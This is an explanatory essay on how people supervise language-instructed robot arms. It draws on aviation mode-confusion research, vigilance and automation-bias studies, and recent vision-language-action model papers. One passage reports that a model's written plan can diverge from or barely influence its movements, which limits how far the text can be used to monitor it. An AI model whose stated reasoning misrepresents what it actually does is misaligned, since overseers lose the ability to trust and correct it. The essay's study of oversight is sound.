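| Point | Grasp the object at this point in the image |

Commands can also combine these types. Writing them by hand would have been slow, so the team used other AI models to label existing robot recordings, turning about 38,000 task descriptions into nearly 2 million commands.

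To find out how much this could achieve, the researchers had a person give the commands. The person watched the arm and could type a new command or click on the camera image, but had to wait at least two seconds between commands. When the person could use every type of command, the arm succeeded in nearly 100 percent of runs. No single type was best for every task. Pointing worked best for objects that the VLA couldn't identify by name, and motion commands worked best for tasks that involved positions, such as left and right.

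Pointing is especially useful to a supervisor because a click shows which of two bowls on the counter the owner means, and the VLA does not have to interpret "the starter." But the near-perfect result required one person's full attention on one arm, which is much of the work that automation was supposed to save. The arm also did not always take motion commands literally. When told to move left, it tended to head for an object on the left.

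Verbal coaching works similarly, with a person supplying the steps. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) describes a robot that was told to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, a task for which the company had collected no demonstrations. Given only that instruction, the robot made a few false starts and did part of the task but didn't finish it. It did much better when a person talked it through the task one step at a time. The company supports this with videos rather than success rates.

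In an interview reported in BusinessGhana's *Physical Intelligence a hot robotics startup says its new robot brain can ...*, the company's researchers recalled that an early air fryer experiment succeeded 5 percent of the time, and 95 percent after the team spent about half an hour improving how they explained the task. These figures come from memory of a single experiment and concern better phrasing, not step-by-step coaching. They fit the results of Jeong and colleagues, in which the same VLA did far better with different words.

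It is also unclear how new the task was to the model. The Decoder's *Physical Intelligence shows robot model with LLM-like generalization, flaws included* describes a clip in the training data in which another robot arm opens an air fryer drawer and puts a bottle inside. The coaching may have worked partly because the model had already been trained on something very similar, so an owner with a more unusual appliance should expect coaching to work less well.

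Coaching helps oversight because the owner can check each step before giving the next, but this advantage may not last. After several coached attempts, Physical Intelligence trained a planner on the coach's instructions, and the robot could then load the air fryer by itself. The owner no longer has to talk the robot through the task, but also loses the pauses between steps that gave them time to notice a mistake.

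### Why the movement may not match the read-back

A correct read-back does not guarantee the correct movement, because the VLA, not the read-back, produces the movement. The same is true of a robot's explanation of its own work. The planner can read back "Fridge: bowl of sourdough starter," get the owner's approval, and send the VLA the right instruction, and the arm can still fail. In the cube-sorting task, even if a planner had read back the correct basket for every cube, the arm would have succeeded in only 2 of 30 runs with the reworded instruction.

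Using one model for both jobs would not remove the problem, because the sentence and the movement would still be separate outputs. Better VLAs narrow the gap. π0.7 did much better than its developers' earlier models when told to put dishes in the trash and trash in the dish bin, the reverse of what it had seen in training. That is a good sign for the starter example, because the owner also wants the robot to do something unusual with a bowl of food that looks old.

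A manufacturer can test for the problem by keeping the scene the same and changing only the instruction. It could put a bowl of starter on the counter, tell the robot "fridge" in half the runs and "bin" in the other half, and record where the bowl ends up. Testing only the instruction that matches the robot's habits would miss the problem. Twenty runs without an error are still compatible with a true error rate of up to about 14 percent, and it takes about 300 error-free runs to lower that limit to 1 percent.

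The robot can also run a final check before the gripper opens. Software separate from the VLA could compare the bowl's position with the approved list and keep the gripper closed if the bowl is over the bin. This works only if the software can recognize the bowl and the bin, and it wouldn't prevent the arm from dropping the bowl on the way. To step in earlier, a supervisor has to be able to see where the arm is heading.

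## Knowing the robot's current state and next move

A camera may show the supervisor an arm moving left with a bowl in its gripper, but not whether the arm is heading for the fridge or the bin, whether this is its first attempt or its third, or whether someone else is steering it. Each affects what will happen if the supervisor says something now.

A mode is a state of the machine that determines how it behaves, so the same input can have different effects in different modes. Mode confusion occurs when the supervisor thinks the machine is in one mode but it is in another. Most of the evidence comes from airliners, where pilots were already supervising complicated automation in the 1980s.

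### Mode confusion in the cockpit

Sarter and Woods (1993), in *Cognitive Engineering in Aerospace Application*, studied how pilots used the Boeing 737-300's flight management system, a computer that can fly a programmed route. They sent a questionnaire to 887 pilots at one airline, and 135 replied. About two thirds of these agreed that the automation still surprised them, and 45 percent agreed that it had modes and features they didn't understand. Pilots with problems to report were probably more likely to reply, so these figures may be too high.

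In 28 reports, the system had changed mode without a command. For example, if a pilot selected a rate of climb too high for the aircraft to maintain its speed, the computer switched modes to protect the airspeed. The rate of climb could then change dramatically.

Sarter and Woods then tested 20 pilots on a one-hour simulated flight from Los Angeles to San Francisco. Fourteen had flown highly automated airliners for an average of about 1,000 hours, and six were finishing their training. An instructor played the other pilot and the air traffic controller, while an observer recorded what each pilot did and asked questions at quiet moments.

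| What the pilots had to do | Result |
|---|---|
| Carry out routine tasks, such as changing the route | Fewer than 6 of 20 had difficulty with any of them |
| Explain how to abort a takeoff at 40 knots | 16 of 20 left out a necessary step |
| Predict the two main mode indications during takeoff | 5 of 20 predicted both |
| Give the altitude at which the mode for abandoning a landing becomes available | 5 of 20 knew it |
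| Name all three ways to leave the automatic approach mode | 3 of 20 could |

Sixteen pilots left out the step of disconnecting the autothrottle, which controls engine power. Below 64 knots, the autothrottle pushes the throttles forward again after the pilot pulls them back. Three of the 16 realized their mistake when the researchers asked about the autothrottle directly. Of the four pilots who got it right, one was following what he thought was standard procedure and didn't know why the step mattered. The pilots only described an aborted takeoff, so the result doesn't show how they would have reacted if they had felt the throttles move.

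A manufacturer could watch owners use a kitchen robot for a week of routine chores, see few problems, and still not know whether the owners understand the robot's modes.

During the descent, the researchers also turned off the simulated radio signal that guides an aircraft to the runway. This removed some markers from the pilot's main display, and some pilots took several minutes to notice, even though they were looking straight at the display. A robot that signals a lost microphone connection by removing a small icon would have the same weakness.

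Another mistake was to enter a new target, such as an altitude, without activating a mode that would act on it. Five of the six pilots in training and two of the 14 experienced pilots did this at least once, and they were surprised when the aircraft did not respond. Sarter and Woods suggest that they were treating the computer like a colleague, who would have understood that a new target was an order. It is even easier to assume this of a robot that understands speech. An owner who says "leave the milk" may never find out whether the planner stored the instruction.

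### How the design contributes

Pilots had gaps in their knowledge, but Sarter and Woods put much of the blame on the design. The system could change its own mode, so pilots had to keep track of changes they had not ordered. One input could also have several meanings. In one aircraft, pilots used the same display to set either a vertical speed or an angle of descent, depending on the mode. A setting of 2,500 feet per minute looked almost the same as one of 2.5 degrees.

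The feedback was also weak. The cockpit usually showed the current modes and targets, but pilots had to collect this information from several displays and work out what it meant. They had the least time to do so when the modes were changing most often, such as during an approach.

People may not discover these gaps for themselves. Pilots could get by with a few familiar modes, so they rarely ran into the ones they misunderstood. After the simulated flight, one said, "I never knew that I did not know this." Asking owners whether they understand their robot is therefore a poor test of their understanding.

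A mode change that nobody noticed contributed to a fatal crash in San Francisco in 2013. According to the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) report *Crash of Asiana Airlines Flight 214*, the aircraft was too high on its approach. The pilot tried to descend faster but selected an autopilot mode that made the aircraft start climbing, because it was below the altitude set in the system. The pilot then disconnected the autopilot and pulled the thrust levers back to idle, which put the autothrottle into HOLD, a mode in which it does not control airspeed.

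Neither the two pilots nor the observer in the cockpit noticed. The aircraft kept slowing down, and the crew became aware of the problem at about 200 feet. They did not try to abandon the landing until they were below 100 feet, when it was too late. The aircraft hit a seawall, and three of the 291 passengers died.

The pilot switched the mode to HOLD by moving the levers, but had not intended to turn off the speed control. This mode confusion was only part of the cause. The NTSB also blamed the crew for mismanaging the descent, monitoring the airspeed poorly and reacting late, and it listed fatigue as a contributing factor. But it found that the automation's complexity had made a mode error more likely, and that neither Boeing's documentation nor the airline's training had explained the automation adequately.

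### Searching a design for mode confusion

Designers can look for such traps before anyone uses the machine. In *Formal Verification of Human-Automation Interaction*, Degani and Heymann (2002) described a method for doing this and applied it to an airliner's autopilot. The analyst draws one diagram of the machine's real states and the events that move it between them. A second diagram shows what the user believes about the machine, based on the display, the manual and the training.

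The user's diagram can be simpler than the machine's. A driver doesn't need to know which gear an automatic transmission is in to drive to the shops. But the user's diagram must separate any two states that the user has to treat differently.

The analyst then runs the two diagrams side by side. Both start in the same state and receive the same events, except that the user's diagram doesn't register events the user cannot perceive. The analyst lists every pair of states that can result and looks for pairs that disagree. The method also finds changes the user can trigger unknowingly, and changes the user expects but the machine will not make. A computer can do the search, which helps because the number of pairs grows quickly.

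Suppose the kitchen robot has four states: executing a step, retrying a failed step, waiting for an answer, and being driven remotely. The owner is in the next room, thinks the robot is still moving plates to the sink, and calls out "continue."

| The robot's actual state | What "continue" does | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Executing: carrying a plate to the sink | Nothing changes | The owner gets what they expected |
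| Retrying: picking up a plate that slipped | The robot keeps trying | The owner gets what they expected, a little later |
| Waiting for an answer: "Should I put this bowl in the bin?" | The robot takes it as a yes | The owner loses the sourdough starter |
| Remotely driven: a technician is steering the arm around the kettle | Control returns to the planner, which resumes its last step | The arm moves while the technician thinks they are steering it |

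The robot can be in any of four states, and the owner can believe it is in any of the four, so there are 16 combinations, and the owner is wrong in 12 of them. Some of these errors are harmless. The owner can treat executing and retrying as one state, "working," because "continue" has the same effect in both, but waiting for an answer has to be a separate state.

At first, the robot is executing and the owner believes it is. When the robot reaches the bowl, it puts its question on a screen in the kitchen and waits. The owner does not see the screen and still believes the robot is executing. When the owner says "continue," the robot resumes executing, so the owner's belief is correct again, but the arm is now carrying the starter to the bin.

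A search that compared only the final states would miss this mistake. The analyst has to split "executing" into two states, one where the robot has permission to empty the bowl and one where it doesn't. Choosing the right states is much of the analyst's work, and the search cannot find a confusion that the diagrams leave out.

The manufacturer could fix this by never accepting "continue" as an answer to a question. The owner would have to name the item or press a button next to its photograph. Running the search again would still find cases where the owner thinks the robot is working while it waits, but the mistake would only cause a delay. For remote driving, the software could accept "continue" only from the person who is steering.

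SUPERMAN has only six states, so this method would have suited it well. A planner that interprets a whole conversation has no short list of states, since any earlier sentence might change how it responds to the next one. Designers can still apply the method to the ordinary software around the planner, such as the parts that store approvals and determine whose commands count.

### What acts as a mode in a language-instructed robot

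A robot that takes orders in words may have few labeled modes, but at least four other things change what an order does, as a mode would. One is the current subtask. "Put it down" is harmless while the arm is holding a plate over the counter, but the same order would lose the starter if the arm were holding it over the bin. An owner who can't see the arm can't know what the order will do.

Remembered instructions also act as modes. Suppose the owner once told the robot to throw away any open milk before a vacation. If the planner still has that instruction in memory, "tidy up" now means something different. A crew in Sarter and Woods' survey had a similar problem. Air traffic control had told the crew to level off lower than planned, but they had not changed the cruising altitude in the computer. When the time came to descend, the aircraft stayed level and its speed fell from 280 to 190 knots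 while they worked out why. After they started the descent, the computer made the aircraft descend at 6,000 feet per minute to get back to its planned path.

A correction can last longer or shorter than the owner expects. "Leave that" might apply to one carton, to all the milk, or to everything until the job is done. Pilots often reported that a new cruising speed did not carry over to the descent. The computer used the old descent speed, so the aircraft sped up when the pilots expected it to slow down.

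The owner also needs to know who or what is controlling the robot. The planner may be choosing the steps, a remote worker may be driving the arm, or another member of the household may have given an order that the owner did not hear. Sarter and Woods note that automation is harder to track when several people can give it input without everyone's agreement.

There is little evidence about mode confusion in language-instructed robots, and this argument rests mostly on aviation research. The cockpit percentages do not predict how often a householder would misjudge a robot. Pilots have much more training, and their buttons have a limited number of functions, which suggests that householders would do worse. But a household robot, unlike an aircraft, can usually stop and wait, and the householder can ask it in plain words what it is doing.

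A manufacturer could gather direct evidence by pausing the robot at random moments and asking the owner what it would do if they said "continue." Sarter and Woods warn that such questions can draw the owner's attention to whatever matters, so it would be wise to include some trials without questions, where the tester watches whether the owner reacts when the robot changes mode.

### Telling the supervisor about a change

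Existing standards occasionally require machines to announce changes of mode. For *A Taxonomy of Human-Robot Teamwork Requirements*, Mavridou, Taylor and colleagues (2026) collected 361 requirements from standards, regulations and research papers, then checked the taxonomy's categories against another 448 from different sources.

| Type of requirement | Among the first 361 | Among the other 448 |
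|---|---|---|
| Show the robot's status | 35 | 40 |
| Make clear who is responsible for what | 13 | 16 |
| Announce changes of mode | 10 | 6 |

These counts do not measure importance, since one strict rule can matter more than ten vague ones. But a company that assembled its specification from existing documents could easily produce a status screen that is always correct but never draws attention to a change. Mavridou and colleagues also found few requirements about failure, restart and handover, when control is likely to change.

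They quote a NASA standard that requires a robot to announce "mode changes of any safety-critical operations." This wording suits a spacecraft, but it would not protect the starter, because throwing away food is not safety-critical. For a household robot, a better rule is to announce any change that gives the owner's words a new effect. For example, the robot would announce when it starts waiting for an answer, because "yes" then takes on a new meaning.

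Jalaeian, Morey and Rayo (2025), in *Joint Activity Design Heuristics for Enhancing Human-Machine Collaboration*, offer more detailed advice. The display should show the current mode, what the machine is trying to achieve in it, how it works in that mode, and what would make it switch to another. The current mode should stay permanently visible, and people should be able to predict what the machine will do next. For the kitchen robot, the display could look like this:

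- Now: carrying plates to the sink
- Next: ask you about the bowl
- Still in force: "leave the milk," today at 10:42 (cancel)
- In control: the robot

The line about the milk would let the owner confirm that the planner had stored the instruction, and cancel it once it no longer applied. Ordinary software should fill in as much of the display as possible from recorded commands and approvals, because lines written by the planner can contain the same kinds of errors as its other output.

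Jalaeian and colleagues based their advice on 120 articles and revised it after feedback from two groups of practitioners (eight and thirteen people). They say the advice still needs empirical testing. It is consistent with the cockpit studies but draws on much of the same literature, so this agreement is not independent support.

An owner who is washing up will not be looking at a screen. Sarter and Woods suggest announcing changes by sound or touch, since people's eyes are often busy. But if the robot beeped at every retry, the owner would soon ignore it, as people do with alarms that sound too often. It could instead beep when it begins waiting for an answer or when a remote worker takes control, and update only the screen when it retries a plate.

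A notice cannot reveal a mistake that the robot has not detected. Jalaeian and colleagues therefore recommend that displays help people see when a machine's model of the world is wrong, even if the machine has detected no error. The photograph beside the read-back does this before the robot starts, and the display could keep showing both while the robot works.

### Showing where the robot will move

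A description like "carrying the bowl" doesn't show the robot's route. Verplank's 1979 predictor display showed an undersea vehicle's predicted movement. Such vehicles send pictures to the surface slowly because sound carries little data through water, so the vehicle has moved by the time the operator sees a picture. A computer predicted the vehicle's position from a model of the vehicle and the operator's commands, then drew it on the latest picture. The operator could steer by the prediction instead of moving the vehicle a little and waiting for a new picture.

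Augmented reality can do something similar for a robot arm by drawing its planned movement over the real room. In *Communicating Robot Arm Motion Intent Through Mixed Reality Head-mounted Displays* (2017), Rosen, Whitney and colleagues asked 32 people to judge whether planned arm movements would hit blocks on a table. With the headset, people were 16 percent more accurate and took 62 percent less time than with the next best display. However, the participants only had to judge paths, which is just one part of supervision.

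The method also assumes the robot has a complete path to show. In the experiment, a conventional motion planner calculated the whole movement in advance. A VLA typically computes only the next action chunk, which may last about a second, and then observes the scene again. If the arm needs four seconds to carry the bowl across the counter, the first chunk covers about a quarter of the trip. It may show that the bowl is moving left, but not whether it will stop at the fridge or the bin.

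The display could show the next second of movement as a solid line, since the robot is about to carry it out, and mark the planner's intended destination with an outline. When the line starts to lead away from the outline, the supervisor has a reason to look closer. A dotted line all the way to the fridge would be misleading, because it would make a guess look like the VLA's actual plan.

### Explaining the robot's choices

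Knowing where the bowl is going does not tell the owner why. Researchers use the word transparency for how well a display helps people understand what a machine is doing, why, and what will probably happen next. Jessie Chen and her colleagues at the US Army Research Laboratory divided it into three levels, which build on the idea of situation awareness:

| Level | What the display shows | Example in the kitchen |
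|---|---|---|
| 1 | The machine's current actions and plans | "I plan to put this bowl in the bin" |
| 2 | Its reasons | "The contents are gray and smell is unknown" |
| 3 | Likely outcomes and uncertainty | "This cannot be undone, and it may be a starter" |

Mercado, Rupp, Chen and colleagues tested these levels in *Intelligent Agent Transparency in Human–Agent Teaming for Multi-UxV Management* (2016). Thirty people directed a simulated group of uncrewed vehicles with help from a software agent, which recommended one of two plans and was sometimes wrong. As the display added levels, from the first alone to all three, people got better at accepting good recommendations and rejecting bad ones. Their response times and workload did not increase.

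More explanation is not always better. Wright, Chen and colleagues (2016), in *The Effect of Agent Reasoning Transparency on Automation Bias*, had people guide a simulated convoy with advice from a route-planning agent that was right 66 percent of the time. People who saw reasons for the advice made better choices and were less likely to accept bad advice than people who saw none. A third group, which saw more detailed reasons, performed worse and showed more automation bias than the group that saw less detailed ones.

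The two results are compatible because the displays and tasks differed. They suggest a reason helps when it gives people something they can check. "The contents are gray" is useful to an owner who knows a starter is gray. A paragraph about color, texture and food safety takes longer to read and may only make the recommendation sound well researched.

In these experiments, the researchers also controlled what the agent displayed, so the reasons shown were tied to the recommendation that people had to judge. A language-instructed robot generates its own reasons, which may be only weakly related to how it moves.

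### Written reasoning as a display

Some VLAs write a short plan before they move, such as "The bowl holds a starter. Put it in the fridge. Move the gripper right." A supervisor can use this text to predict the movement if the two tend to match. Correcting the robot by editing its text works only if the text also controls the movement, and text can match the movement without controlling it.

Testers can check whether the robot's movement depends on its written plan by editing the plan, much as they edited instructions in the fridge-or-bin test. If the robot takes the bowl to the fridge regardless of the edits, its movement depends on something else, such as the camera image or the original instruction. Comparing the plan with the movement isn't enough, because the same image may have produced both.

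Research from 2025 suggests that a VLA's written plan influences its movements but does not fully control them. In *Do What You Say*, Wu, Li and colleagues found that a VLA could write a correct plan and then produce movements that did not achieve it, especially in situations unlike its training. They had the VLA propose several movements, simulated the result of each, and had another model choose the one that best matched the plan. On tasks that combined familiar behaviors in new ways, this improved performance by up to 15 percent over earlier methods. The method depends on a good simulation, which is harder to build for sticky dough than for a wooden block.

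*Training Strategies for Efficient Embodied Reasoning* (2025) examined why written reasoning helps robots. Models trained to write reasoning still outperformed ordinary VLAs when they skipped the writing during the task. Part of the benefit therefore comes from what the model learns in training, and a robot can make a sensible movement without writing a reason for it. The study also found that models could make better use of what they had learned when the text was available as they chose a movement.

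*More Than Meets the Eye?* (2025) reports a more pessimistic result from driving models that write their reasoning before planning a car's path. Removing the reasoning barely affected the quality of the plans, while removing information about the car's motion and route made them much worse. A robot arm may behave differently, but the result shows that a model can produce plausible reasoning and barely use it.

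In the switching tests by Chen, Tian and colleagues, the VLAs often failed to follow a new instruction partway through a task. The planner's screen may therefore show "now moving the bowl to the fridge" while the VLA is still finishing the previous step. The tests support this conclusion only for text passed from a planner to a VLA, because they did not involve reasoning that the VLA wrote itself.

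A supervisor can still learn something from the text, but a bad plan is more informative than a good one. Suppose an owner wants to keep the contents of 100 bowls, and the arm would take 10 of them to the bin. Before moving those 10, the robot writes "bin" for 7 and "fridge" for 3. It writes "fridge" for all 90 bowls that the arm handles correctly. An owner who stops the robot whenever it writes "bin" saves 7 of the 10 bowls. But of the 93 bowls for which it writes "fridge," 3 still go in the bin, or about 3 percent.

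The numbers are invented, and a manufacturer would have to measure the real ones for its own robot, including in kitchens unlike those in its training data. They show why "bin" is a good reason to stop the arm at once, while "fridge" is only moderately reassuring. The display should therefore put the written plan next to a live view of the gripper, because the supervisor has to keep watching the arm even after reading a correct plan.

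## Watching for failures without losing attention

Most people can watch a robot arm closely for a few minutes, but over an afternoon their oversight can weaken in three ways. They may keep watching but notice less as time passes, which psychologists call the vigilance decrement. They may check less often because the robot has made no mistakes so far, which is complacency if they check less than its actual reliability warrants. Or they may read the label "starter" on the bowl at the right moment and still accept a message proposing the bin, which is automation bias. A break can restore attention, but it won't stop a supervisor from trusting the message over the label.

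### How attention declines during a watch

*Vigilance and Target Detection*, a chapter from the US National Academies, traces vigilance research to British airborne radar crews in World War II. The crews flew long patrols over the Bay of Biscay, watching their screens for blips from German submarines. They were well trained and had good reason to try hard, but they missed more blips as a flight went on. The Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study the problem.

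Mackworth had people watch a clock-like dial for up to two hours. The pointer moved in regular steps, and they had to report rare double steps. Accuracy fell by about 10 percent in the first half hour and more slowly after that. In many later experiments, the decline was complete within 20 to 35 minutes, and at least half of it came in the first 15.

The decline also appears in real jobs. In *Ergonomics Must Take Cognitive Capacity Seriously*, Sharpe, Horne and Blacker (2026) cite a review that found performance getting worse within 5 to 15 minutes in military, healthcare, nuclear, air traffic control and lifeguarding work. But they acknowledge that laboratory results do not always carry over to the workplace, where experienced operators can sometimes compensate. They think attention has biological limits that training cannot remove, though they concede that the evidence does not settle this.

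Psychologists disagree about why people detect fewer signals as a watch goes on. A supervisor may miss a failure because they can no longer distinguish it from normal movement, or because they have become more reluctant to call anything a failure. According to the National Academies chapter, the cause is often reluctance. People learn during the watch how rare real signals are and start to want stronger evidence before they respond. The ability to distinguish signals from other events seems to drop mainly in very demanding tasks, such as spotting faint signals among fast-moving events.

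Klein and Feltmate (2025), in *The vigilance decrement*, discuss another possibility, that people stop paying attention for a while, perhaps by looking away or daydreaming. During these lapses, they report neither real signals nor false ones. In the data, this is hard to distinguish from a mixture of greater reluctance to report signals and poorer perception of them.

For the kitchen robot, the right remedy depends on why the supervisor fails to intervene. A larger picture of the bowl helps a supervisor who cannot make out what is in it, but not one who is daydreaming. A supervisor who has become reluctant to act might benefit from a pause button that delays the robot by only two seconds, since they would no longer need to be sure something was wrong before pressing it.

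The chapter also reports that people detect fewer signals when they must inspect more events in which nothing is wrong, and when those events come at irregular intervals. A robot arm that moves all day at irregular intervals is hard to monitor for both reasons.

### Complacency with reliable automation

In 1993, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh tested how well people notice when an automatic system fails while they are busy with another task. Twenty-four people flew a simulated aircraft over four half-hour sessions. They steered and managed the fuel by hand while a computer monitored the engine gauges for malfunctions. The computer missed some, and the participants had to catch those.

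For some participants, the computer's reliability stayed constant, either high or low. For others, it switched between high and low every ten minutes. After about 20 minutes, participants whose computer had constant reliability were substantially worse at noticing its failures. When watching the gauges was their only task, people noticed the failures very efficiently, whether or not reliability varied.

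Complacency in this experiment therefore depended on having other work to do, whereas the performance of Mackworth's participants declined even when they had no other task. Parasuraman and Manzey's review, *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (2010), also found that complacency occurs when manual tasks compete with the automated one for attention. They found that it affects both experts and beginners, and that simple practice does not overcome it.

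A household robot easily creates these conditions. An owner leaves the counter to the robot so they can do something else, and a remote worker may have several robots to watch. If the robot then works properly for three weeks, its reliability will also seem constant.

### How often a supervisor should look

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected to the idea of complacency in 2000. Aerossurance's *Complacency* quotes their complaint that calling operators complacent blames them for missing signals, when the real fault may be "poor systems design." They argued that a missed failure does not prove that someone checked too rarely. A person with several things to watch cannot look at them all at once, so even the best schedule will miss some failures. To call a supervisor complacent, an investigator would have to work out how often the supervisor should have looked and show that they looked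 less often.

We can do that calculation for the kitchen robot. Suppose it is putting away clean dishes, and about once every five hours it starts using the wrong cupboard and continues until someone notices. For each minute this continues, the owner has to spend a minute moving dishes back. Each look takes the supervisor ten seconds, including the time to turn from another task and back.

If the supervisor looks every T minutes, a mistake runs for T/2 minutes on average before they see it. The total cost per minute of robot work is:

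k/T + cT/(2M)

Here k is the cost of a look, M is the average time between mistakes, and c is the cost of each minute that a mistake continues. The total is lowest when the two terms are equal, which gives:

T = √(2kM/c) = √(2 × 1/6 × 300 / 1) = 10 minutes

The table shows the cost of other schedules, in minutes of human time per hour of robot work.

| Time between looks | Looking | Moving dishes back | Total |
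|---|---|---|---|
| 1 minute | 10.0 | 0.1 | 10.1 |
| 5 minutes | 2.0 | 0.5 | 2.5 |
| 10 minutes | 1.0 | 1.0 | 2.0 |
| 20 minutes | 0.5 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| 60 minutes | 0.2 | 6.0 | 6.2 |

Even on the best schedule, a mistake continues for five minutes on average, and the supervisor is not to blame for that. If the robot improves to one mistake every 20 hours, the best interval between checks rises to 20 minutes. A supervisor who then looks half as often is responding correctly, but one who looks only once an hour is complacent by this standard.

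*A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* applied a cost calculation to existing data from a flight simulation. Unlike in the kitchen example, the best checking schedule was the same however reliable the automation was. People with constant, highly reliable automation checked less efficiently than the others, but they became more efficient over time, which the paper describes as inconsistent with complacency. This casts doubt on the idea that people steadily relax as they come to trust a machine, though these people were still checking less efficiently than they could have.

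In practice, a supervisor also rarely knows the true failure rate. A robot that makes a mistake every 17 hours on average could still run for 50 hours without one, and a software update could suddenly change the rate.

The calculation is different for the sourdough starter. Something put in the wrong cupboard stays there until someone finds it, but the starter is gone about half a minute after the arm lifts the bowl. Looking every ten minutes would save it about one time in 20. If the robot makes this mistake once in 1,000 hours, the chance of any one look falling within that half minute is 1 in 120,000. Ten-second looks would then be worthwhile only if losing the starter were worse than losing 330 hours of the supervisor's time. Occasional checking is nearly useless for quick, irreversible mistakes, which is one more reason to keep the approval rule for the bin.

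### Following the machine against the evidence

Skitka, Mosier and Burdick tested automation bias in an experiment they published in 1999, which Skitka describes in *Automation*, a report to NASA. In a simulated flight task, eighty students used a joystick to keep a marker on a moving target, watched a map and responded when gauges entered a red zone. Half had a computer aid that announced each event and gave instructions for responding. The researchers warned them that the aid could be wrong and said the gauges and map were always right.

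Out of 100 events, the aid failed to announce six and gave wrong directions for another six. The error rates in the first two rows below come from Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000), and the last row comes from Skitka's report.

| Measure | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed events that the aid did not announce | 41% | 3% |
| Followed a wrong direction from the aid | 65% | No directions given |
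| Correct responses to all 100 events | 89 | 84 |

The aid improved people's overall performance but led them into errors that rarely occurred without it. A manufacturer that measured only the average would see an improvement, even though, in the kitchen, putting five more plates in the right place does not make up for losing a starter.

The students followed the aid without believing it was perfect. On average they guessed that it announced 81 percent of events, when it actually announced 94 percent. Their errors were more closely related to a feeling that the aid had taken over responsibility for the gauges and the map, which correlated at 0.66 with following wrong directions and at 0.44 with missing unannounced events. These correlations come from 39 people and do not prove that the feeling caused the errors, but they suggest that telling a supervisor "the robot is sometimes wrong" is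 not enough.

Experienced pilots made similar mistakes. Aviation Today describes a simulated flight in which pilots received a false engine fire message. The researchers had reminded them beforehand of five other signs of a real fire. Almost all of the pilots shut down the engine anyway, though they later said in a questionnaire that the message alone would not be enough to diagnose a fire.

Mosier, Skitka and Heers found that airline pilots who described how they had made their decisions were likely to "remember" signs that had not been there. So after the kitchen robot throws something away, its camera recordings are better evidence of what the supervisor could see than the supervisor's account.

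### Evidence from robots and language models

People can also follow a robot they have just seen perform badly. In *Overtrust of Robots in Emergency Evacuation Scenarios* (2016), Robinette and colleagues had a robot guide people to a meeting room, then set off a fire alarm and filled the hallway with artificial smoke. All 26 participants followed the robot, although it had guided half of them badly a few minutes earlier. An emergency leaves little time to think, and people may assume that a robot in a university building is there to help. The result shows how strong the tendency to follow can be, but it is little evidence of how a supervisor would act with plenty of time to watch a robot put away dishes.

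Violette, Wu and colleagues studied a task closer to kitchen work in *Impact of Different Failures on a Robot's Perceived Reliability* (March 2026). They showed 326 people online videos of a robot arm that was supposed to put a disposable water bottle in the trash. Before each video, participants bet two dollars of their pay on either the robot or a coin toss and rated their confidence. The researchers combined the bet and the confidence rating into a score from −5 (very confident in betting on the coin) to +5 (very confident in betting on the robot). The table shows how the average score changed after people saw one failure.

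| What the robot did | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Pushed the bottle without gripping it | −3.40 |
| Moved toward the bottle and froze | −2.46 |
| Put a marker in a mug | −1.68 |
| Threw away a stapler | −0.67 |
| Threw away a reusable thermos | +0.19 |

About 30 people saw each failure, and the difference between the failures just missed the study's threshold for strong evidence, so the ranking is tentative. Still, the thermos case is worryingly similar to the sourdough starter case. The arm moved smoothly and put something reusable in the trash, and people had as much confidence in the robot as before. Of the people who saw this video, 42 percent thought the robot had succeeded, even though the water bottle was still on the table.

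Confidence also recovered quickly. After two more videos of the robot succeeding, 95 percent of all participants bet on it with a confidence of at least 3 out of 5. If supervisors decide how closely to watch from impressions like these, they will watch a clumsy robot closely and relax around one that smoothly picks up the wrong thing. Violette and colleagues measured bets but not how closely people watched, so this prediction is a guess.

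Language models can mislead people who know about their faults. In *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning*, Qazi and colleagues (2025) gave six written medical cases to 44 physicians trained in AI. All of them could consult a language model's advice, but for half of them the researchers had inserted errors into the advice on three cases. Those physicians scored about 73 percent, compared with 85 percent for the others. No group worked without advice, so part of the gap may reflect the loss of good advice rather than the influence of bad advice.

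Attention probably also declines when people supervise robots, since it declines in so many kinds of watching, and supervisors probably become complacent whenever they have other work. The percentages do not transfer, because Skitka's students could check the aid against gauges that were always right, whereas a remote supervisor has only a camera image. None of these studies had people supervise a language-instructed robot for a whole shift while it made rare, plausible mistakes.

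### What helps supervisors stay attentive

Some of the oldest evidence is for breaks. Klein and Feltmate report that Mackworth could reduce or even eliminate the decline with a half-hour break, an interruption such as a telephone call, or feedback on performance. Urging people to pay close attention had no effect. In a later experiment, 30-second interruptions every five minutes greatly reduced both the drop in detections and the slowing of responses.

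A company with remote supervisors could therefore rotate them about every 20 minutes. Sharpe and colleagues note that there are no agreed limits on how long anyone should monitor without a break, so this figure is extrapolated from laboratory research. Each change of supervisor also risks losing information. If the departing supervisor forgets to mention the starter, the next one will be alert but will not know what is in the bowl.

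Briefly returning a task to manual control can reduce complacency. In a 1996 experiment by Parasuraman, Mouloua and Molloy, which used much the same flight simulation as in 1993, people noticed few of the computer's failures during the first 40 minutes. Some then took over the engine gauges for ten minutes, and they noticed significantly more failures after the computer resumed the task. *A connectionist model of complacency and adaptive recovery under automation* (2000) reproduces this effect in a computer model, which provides a possible explanation but no new evidence about people. A supervisor could spend ten minutes sorting the doubtful items on the counter, which would also give them practice at those judgments.

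Planting failures gives supervisors more signals to detect. According to the National Academies chapter, people detect more signals when signals are frequent, and those who train with frequent signals still do better when the signals become rarer. A shift could begin with recordings that contain many mistakes, followed by a few staged mistakes during the work. Supervisors would probably make more needless stops too. In an experiment that Klein and Feltmate describe, raising the share of targets from 2 to 36 percent increased both correct detections and false alarms.

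The evidence on accountability is mixed. Mosier and colleagues found that telling pilots they would be accountable for their performance made no significant difference. Pilots who said they felt accountable did double-check the automation more and make fewer errors, but the researchers noticed this only afterwards, and careful pilots may simply be more likely to feel accountable. In 2000, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced automation bias among students by making them accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. A company can easily warn supervisors that they are responsible for everything the robot does, but the pilot study gives little reason to think the warning would save the starter.

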